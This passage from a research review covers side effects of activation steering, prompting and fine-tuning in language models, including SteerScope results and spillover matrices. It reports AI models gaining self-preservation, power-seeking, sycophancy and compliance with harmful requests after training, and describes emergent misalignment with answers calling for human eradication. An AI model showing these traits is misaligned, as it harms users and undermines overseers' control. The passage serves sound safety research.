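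Because improvements count as negative, they can cancel damage. If steering makes a model answer 10 percentage points more harmful requests and refuse 10 percentage points fewer harmless ones, the two changes add up to zero. Steering to reduce overrefusal risks this trade-off, and a single composite score would not show it.

### Did prompting win?

Yang and colleagues found that no steering method had both higher efficacy and a lower composite than Prompt Steering on either model. In Prompt Steering, a language model writes an instruction to mention the concept, and the researcher puts it before the user's question. Their strongest steering method in this comparison, A-PSR, learns a vector at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

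This doesn't mean that prompting had the highest efficacy. The table shows changes on scales from 0 to 2 for English prompts on up to 50 text concepts. Positive losses indicate damage.

| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
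| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR expressed the concept more than Prompt Steering did, but was worse on at least one of the other two scores. DiffMean was worse than Prompt Steering on all three. The full fine-tuning results are less certain because they come from only 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model.

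The equal weights are arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and recalculated every composite. They counted how often no other method had both a higher concept score and a lower composite than Prompt Steering.

| Random weights | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any mixture equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

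The finding therefore doesn't depend on exactly equal weights. In the last row, another method beat Prompt Steering in about 8 to 11% of draws, so a user who cares about only one or two side effects should look directly at the scores for those effects. The reweighting also can't account for side effects that SteerScope doesn't measure.

The choice of task may matter more than the weights. SteerScope only tests adding a concept, which a user can simply request in a prompt. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding concepts, but worse at removing them, so SteerScope's result may not apply to a user who wants a model to flatter less.

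Dispositions may also respond differently to steering than topics do. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's manner but can't supply the knowledge that an imitation needs.

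Even where steering matched prompting on the target behavior, it may have produced less relevant and less coherent text. Across all behaviors, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, while the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If these averages include very strong steering, they overstate the damage at a sensible steering strength.

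### Choosing the strength

Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20. The target behavior typically peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell as strength increased. A few behaviors, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger settings.

SteerScope found a similar trade-off below the peak, where side effects generally grew with efficacy. A side effect that is harmless at one strength may therefore be harmful at the next. At low strengths, however, some interventions raised the 2B model's MMLU score, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concept and the tested ability share part of their representation.

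The same steering strength α can also have very different effects under two methods. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that on two small models, steering with a probe needed about 20 times the strength that DiffMean needed for a comparable effect. Comparing methods at equal α would be meaningless, so a fair test compares them at equal efficacy or plots the whole curve, as SteerScope does.

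A steering strength that works on the test prompts may be too high elsewhere. Yang and colleagues fixed each method's strength using English prompts, then tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With DiffMean on the 2B model, the concept gain stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance fell more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods whose effect was large enough to compare, including Prompt Steering. Goyal and Daumé saw the same pattern with adversarial text, where the intended effect carried over to new inputs but the protection of other behaviors did not.

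Both evaluations cover only side effects that their designers thought to measure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers more, measuring how steering affects 67 behaviors.

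## One changed trait scored against dozens of others

Testing only a few control behaviors can miss unexpected side effects. Two studies from 2026 instead change one behavior at a time and score the model on a long list of behaviors. This produces a spillover matrix, with a row for each changed behavior and a column for each measured one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by Ong, Sim and colleagues, builds these matrices for steering. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, by Hunter, Terry and colleagues, builds them for prompting and fine-tuning. Someone still has to choose the behaviors, but the matrix covers many pairs that no one would have thought to test.

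### Computing one cell of the steering matrix

The 67 behaviors come from seven areas: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include empathy, humor, asking for clarification, writing unit tests and refusing risky requests. Ong and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behavior, they computed a steering direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair expressed the behavior and the other suppressed it.

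A behavior got a row only if steering it changed its own score in the intended direction, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. This is the same safeguard as counting only successful edits in RippleEdits. Behaviors that failed the check still have a column, because steering another behavior may change their scores.

Each cell comes from four steps.

1. Find the widest range of steering strengths over which the text stays coherent. Perplexity may rise by no more than 20%, and the text must not become too repetitive.
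2. Choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range. At each strength, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts.
3. Have a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores. Average the slopes over all prompts.

The slope for one prompt is

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the judge's score for the measured behavior. Some behaviors tolerate stronger steering than others, so Ong and colleagues multiply the average slope by the width of the range. This gives the total change in score from one end of the range to the other.

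Suppose they steer the model's use of analogies and measure its initiative. These invented scores are averages over the four answers to one prompt.

| Steering strength | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative score | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The numerator is −0.08 − 0.04 + 0 + 0.044 + 0.088 = 0.012 and the denominator is 0.004, so the slope is 3. If a second prompt has a slope of 2, the average slope is 2.5. The range is 0.08 wide, so the cell is 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.20 points.

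The 96 prompts come from six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Varied prompts are needed because a change in a behavior is visible only where that behavior could appear. Steering's effect on unit tests, for example, can't be measured with a request to book a flight. But averaging over all six sets dilutes effects that occur in only one. If steering lowered a safety score by 0.6 points only on the borderline-harmful prompts, the cell would be −0.10, about the smallest effect this design can detect.

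### A third to a half of all pairs

After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, steering had a significant effect on 33% of the tested pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen. Depending on the model, steering one behavior changed an average of 22 to 33 others. The number varied widely with the behavior being steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 others, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

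The median significant effect was 0.20 points in Gemma-3-4B and 0.25 in the other two models. Some effects were much larger, and the table shows several of the largest in Gemma-3-4B.

| Steered behavior | Measured behavior | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Working towards a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Adding security defenses to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
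| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Giving minimal answers | Initiative | −0.90 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

To check whether steering in any direction would have the same effect, Ong and colleagues also steered along random directions. The scores changed by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The control covered only six cells and one random seed. Comparing this change with the median effect also exaggerates the difference, because the median includes only effects large enough to be significant. Still, the smallest effects the design can detect are more than ten times as large as the change from random steering.

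The matrices were also fairly reproducible. When the researchers rebuilt each matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86.

### More elaborate or more terse

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It ranges from terse answers and punchy copy to behaviors that make an answer more elaborate, such as taking initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in stages.

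If this were the only pattern, each cell would be the product of two numbers: how much the steering makes the model elaborate, and how strongly the measured behavior responds to elaboration. Suppose the first number is 2 for explaining policies and −1.5 for minimal answers, and the second is 0.5 for initiative and −0.4 for punchy copy. Steering towards policy explanations would then change initiative by +1.0 and punchiness by −0.8. Steering towards minimal answers would change them by −0.75 and +0.6. In the full 52-by-67 table, 119 such numbers would determine almost 3,500 cells.

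Ong and colleagues estimate how many patterns a matrix contains with the participation ratio:

N = 1 / Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the variance that pattern k explains. Two equal patterns give N = 2, and a split of 90% and 10% gives about 1.2. After they rescaled the columns so that easily changed behaviors didn't dominate, N was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled matrices. Without the rescaling, which is also how they calculated the 64%, N was about 2.3.

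This pattern could be an artifact of the judge. If steering makes answers longer and the judge scores longer answers higher on many behaviors, the scores will rise together. The more a steering direction lengthened answers, the stronger its elaboration effect tended to be, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. But the pattern remained just as dominant after Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length alone could predict. They conclude that the longer answers really contained more initiative, examples and explanation.

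For 43 to 50% of the significant effects, most of the effect comes from something other than elaboration. On the Gemma models, elaboration explains about two-thirds of the significant effects by squared size, but only 41 to 43% of those on four core safety behaviors. A tester who used answer length as a warning sign would therefore be most likely to miss side effects on safety.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

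Similarity scores such as CLaRE predicted fairly well how much an edit would disturb each fact. The obvious equivalent for steering is the cosine similarity between two steering directions. If the directions for empathy and for agreeing with the user point almost the same way, we might expect steering along either one to raise both traits.

The cosine between two behaviors is the same in both directions, but the measured effects often differ. Among pairs in which each behavior significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. One guess is that a thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model that concentrates on its doubts may cover less of the topic. The reversals look reliable, since 39 of 39 pairs in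 Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen passed a stricter test that required both effects to hold up.

Ong and colleagues tested how much similarity could predict by holding out one behavior at a time and predicting its row and column from cosines, using a line fitted to the remaining behaviors. Plain cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, in Gemma-3-12B. Even that figure is inflated, because they chose the best version for each model after seeing the results.

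Some developers check a steering direction by comparing it with the model's refusal direction, assuming that a low cosine means the steering won't affect refusals. The matrices don't support this assumption, because the correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models and not distinguishable from zero in any of them.

### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

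A better forecast has to treat the steered behavior and the measured behavior differently. Ong and colleagues' method needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring a full matrix takes about 128,000 steered answers.

1. For each answer, save the activations at the layer where steering would act and at a layer four or five layers later. Have the judge score the answer on all 67 behaviors.
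2. For each behavior j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activations.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
4. For a steering direction vᵢ, calculate

forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The matrix W estimates what the steering direction becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how that change affects the behavior. A positive result means steering should strengthen the behavior, and a negative result means steering should weaken it.

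With only two activations, suppose v = (1, 0), W turns it into (0.5, 1), and the probe for refusal is (2, −3). The forecast is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−3) = −2, so the steering should reduce refusals. Without W, the forecast would be 1 × 2 + 0 × (−3) = 2, an increase. The reverse forecast, of how steering refusal affects the other behavior, uses a different direction and a different probe, so it can have the opposite sign.

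Among the tenth of cells with the largest predicted effects, the method got the sign right in 68% of cases for Gemma-3-4B, 78% for Gemma-3-12B and 71% for Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. Plain cosine did almost as well on its own top tenth, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The method had a clearer advantage in ranking all the effects of a new steering direction, where its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. The method can also make predictions for behaviors that have no working steering direction.

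The forecasts are better at predicting the direction of a large effect than at finding one. When a flagged cell had one of the largest measured effects, the predicted sign was right 90 to 97% of the time. But the flagged cells included only 18 to 23% of the largest effects. A tester would have to flag half of the matrix to find 62 to 69% of them.

The behavior being measured explains 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, while the behavior being steered explains 5 to 15%. Some behaviors are easy to change, so a behavior's average change in earlier steering experiments identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. Computing that average requires a measured matrix of effects, but a developer who often steers the same model might measure one once, then use the averages to decide which behaviors to check and the forecast to predict the likely direction of each change.

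These results cover the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67 behaviors, the rank correlation for a new steering direction fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

### From steering to fine-tuning

The best-known broad effect of narrow training is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls for human eradication, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain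 it. The reported rate depends heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that it was 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

An overall misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviors changed, so two models with the same rate may need different precautions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored each result on eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of those pairs, the scores for at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible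 result.

Hunter and colleagues measured more traits and didn't start from harmful data. Their 24 traits include sycophancy, power-seeking and narcissism, but also agreeableness, cooperation, certainty and a taste for risk. They increased each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt that instructs the model to show the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 answers that show the trait
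- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, so the main set had 240 runs. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of them because the intended trait barely changed. Most of the excluded supervised fine-tuning runs involved neuroticism, agreeableness, or caring about animals or the user. The fine-tuning matrices therefore provide little evidence about what happens when someone trains an assistant to be kinder.

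### The spillover measure

A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, first decides whether an answer provides any evidence about a trait. If it does, the judge gives a score s from 0 to 100. The spillover from changing trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = z_B(after changing A) − z_B(before)

z_B = (1/σ_B) × average over prompts of ln( q / (1 − q) ), with q = (s + 0.5)/101

Here σ_B is the standard deviation of the logarithms for trait B across the original model and all its changed versions. Dividing by σ_B puts easily changed traits and stable ones on a common scale.

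The logarithm gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 75 increases the logarithm by 1.09, while a rise from 90 to 98 increases it by 1.52. If σ_B is 2, the spillovers are 0.54 and 0.76, so the 8-point rise counts for more than the 25-point one. This makes sense for traits such as compliance with harmful requests, where going from 2 to 10 may matter more than going from 50 to 58. However, readers need to know the trait's starting score to convert a spillover score into points.

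### How much fine-tuning and prompting spill over

In the median of 237 successful runs, the average change in the other 23 traits was 0.27 times the change in the intended one. At this ratio, the unintended changes add up to about six times the intended change. The averages ignore signs, so random variation in the scores also contributes to them, and the ratio would be above zero even without any real spillover.

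Stronger changes to the intended trait came with more spillover (a rank correlation of 0.45). This held for all four methods, including the two that don't change the weights. Yang and colleagues found much the same when they increased steering strength in SteerScope.

Some changes to seemingly harmless traits also raised more worrying ones. The table lists the largest cases under supervised fine-tuning where the effect had the same direction in all three models, with the average change in S.

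| Trait in the training data | Trait that increased | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Taste for risk | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training for cooperation also lowered agreeableness and care for the user, each by 0.52. These are the most extreme of several hundred effects, so their true sizes are probably somewhat smaller.

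### What predicts the spillover

Hunter and colleagues compared many ways to predict the results of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the rank correlation between several of these predictions and the measured spillover.

| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training on all other traits | 0.58 |
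| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | up to about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

The best predictor of the spillover in one model was the spillover in the other two. This may be partly because all three models learned from the same 50 answers for each trait. An answer written to show cooperation also has a tone, a length and an implied attitude to the user, and every model can learn these. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of the data from those of the model. A second, independently written set of answers for each trait would help separate them. If models trained on different sets still showed similar spillover, it would depend on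 the trait rather than on incidental features of the text.

A system prompt can help predict the side effects of fine-tuning without any training. A developer could prompt a model to be more cooperative and look for unexpected changes before fine-tuning it. However, the correlation of 0.58 is too low for this check to rule out other side effects. Example answers in the prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning well on the base model (0.67) but poorly on the assistant version of the same model (0.16).

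Because spillover is only weakly symmetric, researchers using supervised fine-tuning mostly can't learn which harmless traits are risky to train by making a model seek power and seeing which of those traits change. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Under reinforcement learning, the reverse effect was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.56. Hunter and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two training methods.

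Human psychology helps a little in predicting which other traits will change. Traits that go together in people tended to change together in the models, but there were clear exceptions. For example, cooperative people tend to be more agreeable, but training for cooperation made a model less agreeable.

### Training on nothing in particular

The average spillover from training on other traits predicts side effects as well as a system prompt does, even though it contains no information about the trained trait. For example, the prediction for how cooperation training changes self-preservation is the average effect on self-preservation of training on every trait except those two. Each model therefore seems to change in some characteristic ways whichever trait is trained, which Hunter and colleagues call drift.

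To test this, they built three control datasets the same way as the others, but without trying to bring out any trait, and trained each model on them. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The table shows the three traits they single out.

| Trait in Qwen3.5-9B | Average drift | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
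| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

For these traits, neutral training caused only a fifth to a third of the drift. Fine-tuning itself therefore explains some of the drift, but training on almost any pronounced trait seems to push the model further in the same direction.

Drift may explain part of the rise in worrying traits after training on benign ones. Cooperation training raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 across the three models, but the typical fine-tuning run raised it by 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B. Much of the apparent link between cooperation and compliance may therefore be a general effect of training. Subtracting the drift from each column would show which links are specific to a pair of traits.

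The drift in Qwen3.5-9B also correlates at 0.88 with the differences between the assistant and its base model, and at 0.72 after a correction for traits that only moved towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning may be undoing some of the model's assistant training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats emergent misalignment as the erosion of existing alignment rather than the learning of new behavior. The evidence from neutral training is weaker, because its effects correlated with the differences between assistant and base model at only 0.43.

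Which model writes the training answers may matter too. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) on answers that other models had written without instructions about traits. When Qwen3-8B or GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, Llama's traits moved towards that model's traits (correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, respectively). With Nemotron's answers, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance.

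Ordinary task training doesn't always cause this much drift. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) on school math problems and measured "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). At small and medium amounts of training, most changes were within the margin of error. They became pronounced only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and a penalty that kept the model close to its original output almost eliminated them. Hunter and colleagues found clear shifts after only 50 answers, perhaps because open-ended answers to questions about values reveal more of a personality than solutions to math problems.

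Task training also has side effects outside personality. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), fine-tuning on programming examples improved a model's Python but increased its stereotype bias, and most ways of selecting medical training data made the model less truthful on other questions.

### Shared patterns depend on the list

Like the steering matrices, the trait matrices contain a few broad patterns. Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits to find groups that change together. Three factors explained about half of the variance and appeared in all three models. The first combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-seeking, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness. The third combines honesty, humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

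None of these factors resembles the split between elaborate and terse answers that dominates the steering results. The difference may come more from the lists of behaviors and traits than from steering and fine-tuning themselves. Most of Ong and colleagues' behaviors are qualities of a helpful answer, such as examples and next steps, and a longer answer has room for more of them. Hunter and colleagues chose traits from psychology and AI safety. The dominant pattern in a matrix, and the share of variance it explains, depend on what the researchers measured.

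There is some causal evidence that patterns like these can carry side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions already present in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

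### Judges and single runs

Each study used a single model to score the answers. A second model gave similar scores to a sample of them, with rank correlations of 0.93 for Ong and colleagues and 0.92 for Hunter and colleagues, but two models can share the same mistakes. A member of Ong's team rated 15 behaviors without seeing the first model's scores, and only four reached the team's pass mark, a correlation of 0.70 between the two sets of ratings. The lowest correlation was 0.30. The team member's ratings were corrected versions of a language model's drafts, so they are only a partly independent check.

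The four behaviors that passed were detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies. Initiative and giving examples, which appear in most of the largest effects, were not among them. Hunter and colleagues checked agreement with people only by looking at a few examples. Two models don't always agree closely either. Schreiber and Goldstein found a rank correlation of only 0.60 between two that judged misaligned answers.

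Fine-tuning adds another source of uncertainty, because the same data can give different results with a different random seed. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model once. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 open models with two seeds, and three showed significant emergent misalignment with only one. In Llama 3.1 (70B), the average alignment score fell by 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed, which was not significant, and by 2.06 with the other. A single cell in the trait matrix could easily change by as much on a rerun. Findings that average over many cells, such as the ratio of 0.27, are much more reliable, as are effects that appear in all three models.

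Steering involves no training run, so this problem doesn't arise in the same form. But Ong and colleagues calculated each steering direction from a single set of about 50 prompt pairs. Another set would give a slightly different direction and possibly different side effects.

### When a side effect follows from the meaning

A significant cell isn't necessarily an error. Ong and colleagues define initiative as volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for, and minimal answers as those that leave such extras out. Steering towards minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points, one of the largest effects in the matrix. The definitions make this drop expected, so it is closer to propagation than to spillover.

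Ong and colleagues tested whether contradictions of this kind explain their results. They identified pairs of behaviors that almost never both scored high in unsteered answers. These pairs made up 12 to 17% of the significant effects, almost exactly their share of all pairs, so they were not overrepresented. The test doesn't cover pairs that overlap in meaning without excluding each other, such as explaining an idea in stages and giving examples.

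To reduce overlap in their test questions, Hunter and colleagues scored the reference answers for each trait on all the other traits, then removed or rewrote questions that also measured something else. Editing the questions can't remove overlap between the traits themselves. Power-seeking and self-preservation, for example, are related however the questions are worded, and a change in one after training on the other appears in the matrices as spillover like any other.

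Even an unrelated side effect may be welcome. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that steering against unwanted traits, such as sycophancy, also affected how readily models refused requests. Most runs made the models safer, but one on Llama made the model less safe. Each result comes from a single run. Whether a change is good can also depend on the use. A student may benefit from a tutor that takes more initiative, while a programmer who asked for a one-line fix may not want extra suggestions.
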